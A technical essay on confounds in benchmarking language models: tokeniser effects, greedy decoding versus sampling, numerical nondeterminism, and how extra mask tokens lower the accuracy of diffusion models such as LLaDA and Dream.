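A tester can repair the end of a prompt, but the model has already learned from text split by its tokeniser. To study how the tokeniser affects training, Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite, a collection of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers. Tokens that several vocabularies share started training with the same vectors.

The team wrote 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", and translated them into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. They added small sets of mathematics and science questions. Native speakers then altered the questions as real users might, with typing errors, missing accents, text from the wrong keyboard or decorative lettering, which produced about 5,000 items in total. The team measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost when the questions changed.

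The models lost 24% of their accuracy on average, ranging from 17% for the model with the TokenMonster tokeniser to 27% for the one with Tekken. TokenMonster has a vocabulary of only 32,000 entries, built from English text, yet its model lost the least accuracy across five languages. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this is because TokenMonster tends to split a word in the same way whatever the capitals and spaces around it. The smaller loss came with lower accuracy on the unaltered questions.

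Decorative letters caused the largest average loss, 53%. The model with XGLM's tokeniser lost only 11%, because that tokeniser converts decorative letters to plain ones before the model receives them. This is the study's clearest example of a difference caused by a single design feature. Most of the other differences are harder to explain because the tokenisers vary in many ways.

Making the model larger didn't remove the weakness. Three models with Llama 3.2's tokeniser and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%. The amount of training text didn't explain the differences in robustness between models. The fourteen models each trained on 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for the model that works in bytes and 471 for the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser. When the team retrained four models on equal amounts of text, the models' accuracy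 on the unaltered questions changed, but the differences in robustness remained.

TokSuite scores models by the log-likelihoods of whole answers rather than one-token answers. But it alters the questions, and limiting answers to one token doesn't affect how the questions are tokenised.

On clean English text, the tokeniser often matters much less. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) compares otherwise similar models trained with six tokenisers at two sizes, roughly 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. At the larger size, average scores on English reasoning benchmarks ranged only from 54.7% to 56.3%, and the ranking at the smaller size did not reliably predict the ranking at the larger one. In translation, the differences were larger and more consistent. After further training on translations, the smaller model with a multilingual tokeniser made fewer errors than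 the larger model with GPT-2's tokeniser, which was built from English text. The tokeniser is therefore less likely to distort a comparison in English than one in several languages.

If some property of a tokeniser predicted its effect on scores, a tester could measure that property and correct for it. Lopardo and colleagues looked for one by calculating 29 measures, such as tokens per word, for the tokenisers of 159 models and comparing them with the models' scores in nine languages. Nineteen measures were significantly correlated with the scores, but the strongest correlation was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. After the team accounted for model size, any one measure explained at most another 1.5%, and combining measures in pairs hardly helped.

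Almost every measure also correlated moderately with better performance on one task and worse performance on another. A new measure of how well tokens match natural word boundaries had a correlation of −0.85 with English performance in TokSuite, but the team had expected a positive correlation, and the correlation disappeared in another set of models. Vocabulary size was no better as a predictor, since three TokSuite models with vocabularies of around 256,000 entries ranked far apart.

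The 159 models are small, with up to about a billion parameters excluding token embeddings, and many scored close to chance on some tasks. Better predictors may exist for larger models, but testers don't yet have a formula for removing the tokeniser's effect from a score.

### Nuisance or part of the model

A good test should arguably remove the tokeniser's influence wherever it can, because some of these effects look like faults in the measurement. A space at the end of a prompt has nothing to do with what a model knows about chemistry. Regrouping the digits almost doubled Llama's arithmetic score without changing its weights, so the original 36.5% was a poor measure of the arithmetic it had learned. Developers also often treat the tokeniser as a replaceable part. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Meta reused GPT-2's tokeniser for its OPT models, and that many other developers have used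 ready-made tokenisers.

The opposite view is that the tokeniser belongs to the model as much as its weights do. Llama can't simply switch to Qwen's tokeniser, because its weights have adapted to one way of splitting text. Xu and colleagues conclude that models learn "not only language but also the tokenizer". A tokeniser that packs more text into each token also lets a model train on more text in the same number of steps. Altıntaş and colleagues give this as one reason for training their models on equal numbers of tokens rather than equal amounts of text. Removing every effect of the tokeniser from the score would also remove the benefits of a good one.

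Both views are right, but about different claims. Suppose the claim is about a training method, such as that diffusion training makes a model better at using distant context than autoregressive training does. The tokeniser is then a nuisance variable, because either method can use any tokeniser. One-token answers are not enough to support such a claim, since the tokenisers may have affected what the models learned. Of the pairs that Piskorz and colleagues compared, Dream and Qwen 2.5 are probably safer in this respect than LLaDA and Llama 3, which were trained separately. Dream started from Qwen 2.5's weights, so the two are likely to split text in much the same way.

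Claims about a mechanism are often easier to support, because the tester can compare a model with itself. When Piskorz and colleagues moved the useful examples further from the question, the model, its tokeniser and the examples stayed the same, so the tokeniser is an unlikely cause of the fall in accuracy, though it can still affect the size of the fall. If the mechanism involves the tokeniser, as it seems to when a model looks for a letter inside a long token, the tester should deliberately vary how the text is split into tokens instead of holding it constant.

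If the claim is about a product, such as which of two models will answer a company's questions more accurately, the tokeniser is part of what the company is buying. XGLM's treatment of decorative letters should count in its favour if customers use such letters. The tester should remove only the effects that the test introduces, such as a trailing space that the company's own prompts won't have. Giving both models an identical prompt may be the wrong way to do this, because the same string can end at a token boundary for one tokeniser and partway through a token for the other. Each model should instead receive the prompt format that it will have in use.

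For a claim about training methods, the experiment that would settle the matter is to train models with every combination of method and tokeniser, on the same text. With two of each, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Training method | Tokeniser A | Tokeniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 60% | 66% |
| Diffusion | 64% | 70% |

Diffusion is four points ahead with either tokeniser, and tokeniser B adds six points to either method. A tester who had only the autoregressive model with tokeniser B and the diffusion model with tokeniser A would see diffusion two points behind and wrongly conclude that it is the worse method. If the diffusion model with tokeniser B scored 62% instead of 70%, diffusion would be four points ahead with one tokeniser and four behind with the other. Neither method would then be better in general, and anyone claiming that one was better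 would have to name the tokeniser.

Such an experiment is practical at a small scale. Lotz and colleagues needed a little over 200 hours on a single high-end GPU for most of their smaller models, about 85% less than for the larger ones. But the small models' results predicted which tokenisers would do well at the larger size only for translation, not for English multiple-choice questions, so a small experiment could mislead on the kind of question that one-token tests use. The experiment would also be worth repeating with equal numbers of tokens, to see how much of a tokeniser's advantage comes from letting the model read more text.

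Testing a claim about a mechanism requires no new training. The tester can tokenise the same prompts in several random ways, as Zheng and colleagues did, and check whether the effect persists. If accuracy still falls when the examples are moved away from the question, the fall doesn't depend on the standard tokenisation. To test a claim about a product, the tester need only run each model in its normal format, then repeat the test with other reasonable prompts to see whether the same model stays ahead.

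## Whether greedy decoding represents a model fairly

Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, and the tester does not have to choose a temperature. However, it records only which token was most probable, not by how much. A model that gives the right letter slightly more probability than any other token gets the same score as one that gives it nearly all the probability.

### Two models, two rankings

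Suppose each question in a test has three options, and each option's letter is one token. On every question, Model X gives the right letter a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. Model Y gives the right letter a probability of 0.95 on 80% of the questions and 0.05 on the rest.

| Decoding | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 80% |
| Sampling at T = 0.5, expected accuracy | 47% | 80% |
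| Sampling at T = 1, expected accuracy | 40% | 77% |

Model X is 20 points more accurate than model Y with greedy decoding, but 37 points less accurate with sampling at T = 1. The two models are equally accurate at a temperature of about 0.14, so Y is ahead at almost any temperature people use.

Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. X has some information about every question, and a user could extract it by sampling many answers and taking the most common one. If answers are one token long and the sample is large enough, the most common answer is the greedy answer. The sampled score measures how often a user who asks only once will get the right answer, and Y is much better for that user.

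The tester can report both scores without drawing any samples. If a model gives the right token a probability of pᵢ on question i, a sampled answer to that question is right with probability pᵢ. The expected score over N questions is therefore the mean probability of the right token:

expected sampled accuracy at T = 1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

For model Y this is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. For any other temperature T, the tester raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. The same calculation works for a diffusion model that fills a single mask. The calculation isn't practical for long answers, because the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every text that ends in the right answer.

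The formula counts any probability on other tokens, such as "The", as wrong. A tester who wants to compare only the answer letters can first rescale their probabilities to sum to one.

The mean probability can also show a change that greedy accuracy misses. Piskorz and colleagues measured how accuracy fell as they moved the useful examples away from the question. Suppose that one such move lowers the right letter's probability from 0.90 to 0.50, and a further move lowers it to 0.32, with the other two letters sharing the rest equally. Greedy accuracy stays at 100% after the first move and drops to zero after the second, even though the first move lowers the probability more. Greedy accuracy over a whole test would change more smoothly, because real questions vary in difficulty. But if nearly all the questions are easy for a model, greedy accuracy may barely fall despite a real loss of information.

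### Greedy decoding and sampling on longer answers

Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared the two methods on seven benchmarks. They sampled at T = 1, between 16 and 128 times per question, and averaged the scores. This table gives the greedy score followed by the sampled average for six of their models on a corrected part of MMLU, on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

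| Model | MMLU-Redux | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.6 / 82.4 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 89.6 / 84.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8 / 50.7 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 31.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 64.4 / 61.7 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 65.5 / 64.3 | 82.9 / 81.0 | 55.5 / 36.4 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 52.1 / 49.6 | 74.5 / 73.1 | 48.2 / 35.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 45.9 / 42.0 | 37.8 / 25.9 |

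Greedy decoding usually gave higher scores than sampling, and the choice between them changed the models' ranking on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, Qwen 2 7B was nine points ahead of Yi 1.5 6B with greedy decoding and about one point behind it with sampling. On HumanEval, Llama 3 8B went from above both Yi models to below both.

Sampling harms programs most, probably because one badly chosen token can break them. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a 200-token program has an 18% chance of containing at least one, compared with 0.1% for a one-token answer.

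Song and colleagues found that scores on MMLU were among the most stable, which they attribute to its small set of possible answers. This is only indirect support for using short answers, because the models in this experiment wrote out their reasoning first. Llama 3 8B still ranked last of the six models on MMLU-Redux with greedy decoding but fourth with sampling.

A higher score with greedy decoding doesn't always represent a model more accurately. The team picked out a GSM8K question that Qwen 2 7B got right with greedy decoding but wrong in 89% of 128 samples. Ten karate classes cost $60, and the question is how many a boy can miss before the price per class attended goes above $10. He has to attend six, so he can miss four. With greedy decoding, the model calculated that each class costs $6, subtracted 6 from 10 and answered 4. It got the right number by subtracting dollars from classes,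 so the samples were arguably a better guide to whether it understood the problem.

How much sampling lowers accuracy depends on the temperature. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) had Phi-4 put tree-structured expressions into words and recover them. Accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at a temperature of 0.4 and 13.9% at 1, and it fell much more for the most deeply nested expressions than for shallow ones. The paper argues that moderate temperatures are unlikely to change the ranking of its models, but this is a guess, because it varied the temperature only for Phi-4.

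### Repetition in long outputs

Greedy decoding usually has an advantage over sampling, but the reverse is often true for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 models, including for benchmarking, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. A model that has written the same sentence twice tends to give it a higher probability the third time. Greedy decoding may then repeat the sentence forever, while sampling will sometimes pick a different token and end the loop.

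Greedy decoding can lower a model's score substantially. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, scored 61.7% on a set of problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy decoding shifted the average scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill by 12 to 18 points and those of Qwen2.5-Math by at most 1.7. Comparing these two models with greedy decoding would therefore partly measure their tendency to get stuck.

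Looping can also make a training method look better than it is. In *Beyond Sharpening*, a common reinforcement-learning method seemed to improve the DeepSeek model by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When the researchers made the model answer at the length limit whenever it hadn't finished, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points, because the training had mostly taught the model to finish in time.

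Larger and newer models can have the same problem. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) found greedy decoding to be the worst option for reasoning on both of its mathematics benchmarks. Greedy decoding can also make an evaluation more expensive. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), which asks models to write code for 3D objects, Gemini 3 Flash Lite used about 4,000 reasoning tokens per task at temperature 0.7 but about 63,000 at temperature 0, which raised the price of one benchmark run from $2.47 to $20.34. Gemini 3 Pro did not have this problem.

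Sampling doesn't always prevent repetition. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-0.8B in its reasoning mode on four easy mathematics prompts, at the temperature of 1 that the model's developers suggest for general text. Even so, 39% of the responses reached the 32,768-token limit. With reasoning off and a temperature of 0.6, none of 256 responses reached it.

Developers' recommended settings differ too much to give testers a common standard. According to *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), the developers of Qwen3 recommend a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning and 0.7 without it. Both settings sample from the 20 most probable tokens, or from fewer if a smaller group holds 95% of the probability with reasoning or 80% without it. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) used the developers' recommended settings for several models that plan actions for robots,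 including greedy decoding for RoboBrain and a temperature of 0.6 for MiMo-Embodied. Evaluation programs also have different defaults. Epoch AI lists a temperature of 0 for models that the LM Evaluation Harness reaches over the internet, 0.5 for OpenAI's simple-evals and 1.0 for the program that OpenAI released with its gpt-oss models.

Some testers use greedy decoding for long answers despite the lower scores. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that sampling reduced repetition and improved both its own model and the baseline, but it uses greedy decoding in its main experiments because the results are easier to reproduce. Sampling also takes more compute, because stable scores require many responses per question. *Light-R1* (2025) found that scores for the same model could differ by more than three points between runs with 16 or fewer responses per question.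 With 64 responses, its evaluations came within about one point of published results.

None of this affects a test in which the model writes a single token, because it has no earlier output to repeat. The warning still applies when a model reasons at length before giving a one-letter answer, because a model caught in a loop never reaches the answer.

### Why greedy answers can change between runs

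Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, though in principle it shouldn't. This happens because computers round numbers, which makes the order of addition matter. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model adds many numbers to score the candidates for each token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the scores.

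*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation on shared servers to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The hardware divides up the additions differently for small and large batches, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The company gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

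These small differences can change benchmark scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They used BF16, a common 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 points, or about three of the 30 problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, it was 1.04 points. The two models without special training in reasoning varied by less than two points on AIME and less than one on MATH500.

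Rounding can change which token greedy decoding picks when the top two are close. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one configuration, but in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The lost lead of almost six percentage points is a difference of about 0.125 in the raw scores that go into the softmax, which is one rounding step for a BF16 number between 16 and 32. Model X's lead of 0.40 to 0.30 is a raw-score difference of about 0.29, or a little over two such steps, so rounding would probably change few of its answers.

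Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities directly by running the same questions 50 times alongside different batches of other questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at every probability level, but when one token's score is far above the others, a small change in it has little effect on the token's probability. All of model X's probabilities are between 0.1 and 0.9 and most of model Y's are not, so X would be less stable even though it has the higher greedy score.

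A model's average score can stay almost the same even when many of its answers change. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-3B on 100 GSM8K questions in BF16 and again in FP16, a 16-bit format that rounds more finely. The scores were 27% and 28%, but 19 answers changed between right and wrong, nine in one direction and ten in the other. For Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 66%, only 2% of the answers changed.

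One-token answers avoid most of this variation because there are no later tokens for a small difference to affect. When Du and colleagues gave TinyLlama 100 GSM8K questions, 59 of the outputs differed between the two formats, but only four differed at the first token. However, Qwen2.5-7B's outputs differed at the first token on every prompt, which the team attributes to numerical problems from its training. These first tokens began free-form answers and were not option letters, so the figures are only a rough guide to a multiple-choice test.

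Exact ties are a particular problem when the options are letters. In 30 of TinyLlama's 59 differing outputs, the two leading tokens had the same BF16 score. The software then breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. If A has a lower number than B, the software would choose A in every tie between them, and the model's measured accuracy would depend partly on how often A is the right answer.

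The mean probability of the right token is less sensitive to rounding errors than greedy accuracy is. In a test with 100 questions, a rounding error that flips a near tie between the right token and a wrong one changes greedy accuracy by one percentage point. The same error might change the right token's probability by 0.03, which changes the mean by 0.03 percentage points.

Testers who run models on their own machines can remove most of the variation. With FP32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviation that Yuan and colleagues measured on AIME fell to practically zero, apart from tiny rounding differences, but FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Software that fixes the order of addition adds less overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Either overhead is manageable when each question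 needs only one prediction.

### When greedy decoding is a control

Greedy decoding is a good control when every model makes a single prediction and the claim is about which answer the model ranks first. It adds no sampling noise, and it can't cause repetitive loops in a single prediction. The tester can also publish the mean probability of the right answers beside the accuracy. If the two scores rank the models differently, as they do for X and Y, a claim that one model is better has to specify whether that model ranks the right answer first more often or gives it a higher mean probability.

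On long answers, greedy decoding can lower one model's accuracy and raise another's, compared with sampling. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% on mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 60.0% at a temperature of 0.6. With the same change, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model rose from 95.0% to 97.2% on a logic test. The two models took different tests, and the second change is small, but the much larger losses from looping point the same way. Using greedy decoding for both kinds of model therefore doesn't make the comparison fair, even though the procedure is identical. It is better to run each model with the settings its developers recommend, average many samples, and check whether the ranking survives a change of temperature.

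Some developers don't give testers this choice. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects requests that set a temperature for its reasoning models, and Microsoft's documentation for the same models also lists token probabilities as unsupported. Testers then can't decode greedily or calculate the mean probability of the right token, so they have to estimate accuracy by asking each question many times.

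## What extra mask tokens do to a one-token test

One-token answers and greedy decoding may not be enough to put a masked diffusion model and an autoregressive model on equal terms, even though each makes a single prediction. The diffusion model can only fill masked positions in its input, so the experimenter has to choose how many masks to include. An autoregressive model has no such setting, so the number of masks confounds the comparison if it changes the score.

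### Why real inputs contain spare masks

Piskorz and colleagues could use exactly one mask in their first tests because they knew that every answer was a single letter. Users seldom know how long an answer will be. The name of a capital might take one token or five, and an explanation might take several hundred, so the canvas has to be long enough for the longest plausible answer. A short answer leaves many positions unused. The model eventually fills them with end-of-text tokens, but at the first step they are all still masks.

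Newer designs use fewer extra masks but don't eliminate them. Kuleshov and colleagues call the fixed canvas an immediate limitation of masked diffusion. They describe the usual solution as block diffusion, which generates text in blocks from left to right. The blocks have 16 positions in NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion and 32 in the LLaDA family, so a one-letter answer in a 32-position block still comes with 31 extra masks.

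Speed is another reason to include extra masks, because a model can fill several positions in one call only if the input contains several masks. Piskorz and colleagues argue that, besides the risk of mismatched tokens, fast decoding carries a "mask tax", because the masks themselves make the model worse at using the prompt.

### The same question with more masks

The team expected extra masks to help. Their single-mask tests had shown that LLaDA and Dream rely heavily on text near the mask, and they thought more masks might reduce this reliance and make the models use the whole prompt.

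The researchers mixed 10 useful examples with 40 distractors in random order, so that the model had to process the entire prompt. The prompt ended with "Answer: [" and a varying number of masks. The model predicted every masked position in one step, so no other generated token could influence the first prediction, which was the answer. The researchers scored only that prediction.

LLaDA's accuracy fell steadily as the number of extra masks grew, by up to 23 percentage points for the base version and 27 for the instruction-trained one. Dream's accuracy fell less, but its two versions still lost 6 and 8 points with about 20 extra masks. LLaDA-MoE's accuracy also fell significantly.

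The answer was still one token and decoding was greedy, so the most probable answer must have changed. If extra masks had only made the model less certain, the right letter would still have been the most probable, by a smaller margin, and accuracy would have stayed the same. A perfect model would rank the three letters in the same order however many masks followed.

Losses of this size can reverse a comparison. Suppose the base version of LLaDA is 10 points ahead of Dream's with one mask. If extra masks lower LLaDA's score by 23 points and Dream's by 6, Dream finishes 7 points ahead. The tester's choice of canvas could also shift LLaDA's score by more than 20 points relative to an autoregressive model such as Llama 3, whose score doesn't depend on masks.

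Comparisons of a model with itself are usually safer, but extra masks affect those too. When the team again moved the block of useful examples through the prompt, this time with extra masks at the end, its position made less difference, mainly because accuracy fell everywhere. A tester who used only a long canvas might conclude that LLaDA uses distant and nearby text about equally well, when it was using both badly. Guessing gives about 33% accuracy with three options, and position can make little difference to the accuracy of a model close to that level.

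### Dots instead of masks

Any long run of identical tokens might lower a model's accuracy, whether or not the tokens are masks. To test this, the team replaced the extra masks with a string of dots. The dots lowered accuracy by at most 3 points for LLaDA's base version and at most 10 for its instruction-trained version, compared with 23 and 27 for masks. Dots and masks had largely similar effects on Dream, so its smaller losses may have little to do with masks specifically.

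However, this control changes both the type of extra token and its position. The dots came after a complete line, in which a closing bracket and full stop followed the answer's mask. In the main experiment, the extra masks came directly after the answer's mask, with no bracket, so the model could no longer see that the answer was one token long. Placing the extra masks after the closing bracket would show how much of the difference comes from the masks alone.

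### One mask and a bracket, or two masks

The bracket also makes it less clear what counts as a test with no extra masks. The tokenisers usually treat the closing bracket and full stop as one token. A tester can supply that token and leave one mask for the letter, as Piskorz and colleagues did in their single-mask tests, or stop after the opening bracket and provide two masks, one for the letter and one for the ending. The finished text is the same in both cases, but the model starts from different inputs.

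Piskorz and colleagues report that two masks give mostly the same scores as one mask and a bracket. The missing bracket alone therefore probably explains little of LLaDA's 23-point loss, although it might matter more when many masks follow.

LLaDA-MoE is an exception, with different scores in the two formats. The team takes this as a sign that the model is highly sensitive to the number of masks, but the missing bracket is an equally good explanation because the formats differ in both respects. Either way, reporting only that each answer was one token leaves out a detail that can change this model's score.

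### Longer prompts and other tasks

If masks interfere with the use of context, they should do more harm when the prompt is longer. The team kept the number of useful examples fixed and varied the number of distractors. For LLaDA, the loss caused by extra masks generally grew with the number of distractors, but Dream showed no such pattern.

This fits the idea that masks impair LLaDA's use of context. A simpler possible explanation is that extra distractors make the task harder, so the right letter may have a smaller lead in probability even with one mask. A disturbance of the same size from extra masks would then change more answers. Comparing the letters' probabilities as well as the accuracy would help to separate the two explanations.

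The team also looked for the pattern across tasks, adding several public datasets to their own, including news topics and film reviews. For each task, they measured how much accuracy rose when the prompt had 25 solved examples instead of 5, as a rough guide to how much the task depends on context. They also measured how much accuracy changed when the prompt had 200 extra masks instead of one. With the extra masks, LLaDA lost up to 60 points on some tasks, while Dream never lost more than 12.

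If masks mainly disrupt the use of context, the tasks that gain most from extra examples should lose most from extra masks. The correlations were in that direction but weak, at −0.15 for LLaDA's base version and −0.16 for the instruction-trained one. Each accounts for less than 3% of the variation between tasks. The paper's main text calls this a strong correlation, while its appendix more accurately calls it modest. The evidence that masks matter, which comes from the size of the losses, is much stronger than the evidence from these correlations that masks work by disrupting the use of context.

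HotPotQA is a more natural test, with questions about Wikipedia articles that require facts from more than one passage. The team selected questions that ask which of two things is correct and labelled the options A and B to get one-token answers. They dropped inputs of more than 1,000 tokens. Because the remaining inputs varied in length, they set the number of masks as a proportion of input length.

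The accuracy of LLaDA's base version fell sharply when the masks reached about 5% of the input's length. The paper gives this as 90 to 100 masks, which can't be right because the inputs had at most 1,000 tokens, and 5% of 1,000 is 50. The drop evidently occurs with no more than a few dozen masks, far fewer than a typical canvas contains.

The instruction-trained version was more robust to extra masks on HotPotQA than the base version, but it failed to give a coherent answer with only one or two masks. It also did badly with few masks when labelling points "Above" or "Below". A single mask therefore does not always produce a model's best results. On HotPotQA, testing with exactly one mask would have underestimated the instruction-trained version, while testing with many masks would have underestimated the base version.

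### Influence without loss

The team next used gradients to measure how strongly each input token influenced the answer. A gradient shows how much the answer's score would change after a tiny change to a token's input vector. They added 50 masks to the prompt and scaled the results to run from 0 to 1 for each model and dataset. The last column of the table gives the accuracy losses from the main experiment. For Dream, these are the losses with about 20 extra masks.

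| Model | Influence of masks | Influence of last 50 ordinary tokens | Influence of all ordinary tokens | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 0.234 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 23 |
| LLaDA, instruction-trained | 0.220 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 27 |
| Dream, base | 0.282 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 6 |
| Dream, instruction-trained | 0.144 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 8 |

Comparing the models suggests that the masks' influence does not directly explain the loss of accuracy. In LLaDA's base version, the average mask had about 47 times as much influence as the average ordinary token. The masks had even more influence in Dream's base version, but it lost only 6 points. In LLaDA-MoE's instruction-trained version, the masks had only slightly more influence than the last 50 ordinary tokens (0.188 against 0.150), yet extra masks still lowered its accuracy significantly.

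The gradients show that the answer's score is sensitive to the masks, but sensitivity alone doesn't make the answer wrong. For example, if the masks raise or lower all three letters' scores by the same amount, the order of the letters doesn't change.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Piskorz and colleagues favour the explanation that masks distract the model from the useful examples. Another possibility is that the model has rarely met such inputs. Kuleshov and colleagues describe how training usually chooses the masks. It picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, then masks each token independently with probability t. The chance that the last 50 tokens of a text are all masks is

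t⁵⁰.

At a masking rate of 0.5, the chance that 50 given tokens are all masked is about one in a thousand trillion. At 0.95 it is about 8%, but then about 95% of the earlier text is masked as well. A base model therefore almost never trains on inputs like those in the extra-mask test, where a long, intact prompt is followed by 50 masks. The single-mask test is closer to its training data, which normally includes texts with only a few scattered masks.

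There is good evidence that differences between training and test inputs matter. In *Reducing Pretraining-Generation Mismatch in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) masked only tokens after a random boundary in each training text, leaving the text before it intact. In their most controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a small Qwen model in the same way, except that the text before the boundary was intact for one and corrupted for the other. They then tested both on intact text. In all three repetitions, the version trained on intact text predicted the missing tokens better, giving the right token about 7% more probability on average.

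Lu and colleagues also applied their full method, which adds some left-to-right training, to a larger diffusion model. Its average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 47.3 to 49.7, and every benchmark improved. These modest gains come from changing the text before the masks, not the number of masks after an answer. They make it plausible that unfamiliar inputs cause part of LLaDA's loss, but not all of it.

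LLaDA's instruction-trained version lost more than its base version, which is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Instruction training uses intact prompts followed by masked responses, so the arrangement should have been familiar. The developers also pad short responses with end-of-text tokens to match the longest response in the batch, so short responses in that training have spare positions too.

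*Conditional Inference Mismatch in Structured Diffusion Language Models* instead describes the problem as a mismatch between training and testing. During training, a diffusion model often has text on both sides of the gap. At test time, nothing follows the prompt, so the model ought to average over every possible continuation, which is much harder. This could explain why the missing bracket affects LLaDA-MoE. It is a less convincing explanation for LLaDA's steady decline, because LLaDA has no later text to use with either two masks or 50. But more masks allow more possible continuations, and a model that averages over them badly might do worse as masks are added.

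### Masks as a sign of length

The number of masks also indicates how much room a model has for its response. *Elastic-dLLM* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked where a diffusion model predicted its response would end. Early in generation, an end-of-text token was usually most probable near the last position of the canvas, which was position 512 in the paper's example. The model had apparently learned to use the end of the canvas to predict where the text stops.

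In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues gave the last block of masks the position numbers of an earlier block. The model then wrote text much more like the text in that earlier block. All masks start from the same input vector, so the position numbers must have made the difference, which means that the masks in a row of 50 are not interchangeable.

To explain an uneven pattern on GSM8K, Piskorz and colleagues speculate that instruction training may strengthen this link between masks and length. Because of the padding, the model always has at least as many masks as the correct response needs. It could learn that a short row of masks means a short answer and that a long row may call for a longer one, with reasoning.

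In the letter tests, an expectation of length can't make A more likely than B, but it could make some other token more likely than both, and greedy decoding could then choose that token because it considers the whole vocabulary. If this happens, many of the new errors should be tokens that aren't option letters. If the masks instead interfere with the model's use of the rule, most of the errors should be wrong letters. Counting the two kinds of error separately would be an easy way to test the explanation.

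### Where the models look

The distraction explanation predicts that extra masks reduce the attention given to the examples. Attention is how a model combines information from different positions. Each position gives weights to the positions it draws on, and the weights add up to one, so any weight given to masks is unavailable to the examples.

Extra masks can together take a large share of the attention even if each has a small weight. Suppose that, before the attention weights are scaled to sum to 1, the prompt's tokens have a combined weight of 20 and each extra mask adds 0.2. With 50 extra masks, the prompt's share falls from 100% to 20/30, or 67%, although each mask receives less than 1%.

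This may be why one apparently contrary finding isn't decisive. In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) identified the tokens in LLaDA and Dream that receive far more attention than average. Only about 2% of these were masks, while 61% were line breaks and 29% were end-of-text tokens. So a single mask usually doesn't dominate the model's attention, but many masks could still each take a little. The figure also averages attention from every position in the text, whereas a one-token test depends on the position that produces the answer.

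The attention maps in *Elastic-dLLM* are more informative about the answer position. They show that masks attend mainly to nearby masks and only weakly to tokens the model has already written. LLaDA produces its answer at a mask, so the same tendency would apply there. The maps come from the middle of longer generations, so they are only indirect evidence about a one-step test with a long prompt.

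Attention to masks also fades with distance. *Streaming-dLLM* (2026) concludes that only a limited part of the row of masks carries useful information and that the rest is mostly redundant. *DPad* (2025) reports that a diffusion model can drop most of the distant masks and keep about the same accuracy. If so, LLaDA's accuracy should drop mostly with the first few extra masks and then level off. However, many small attention weights on distant masks could still add up, or canvas length could have its own effect.

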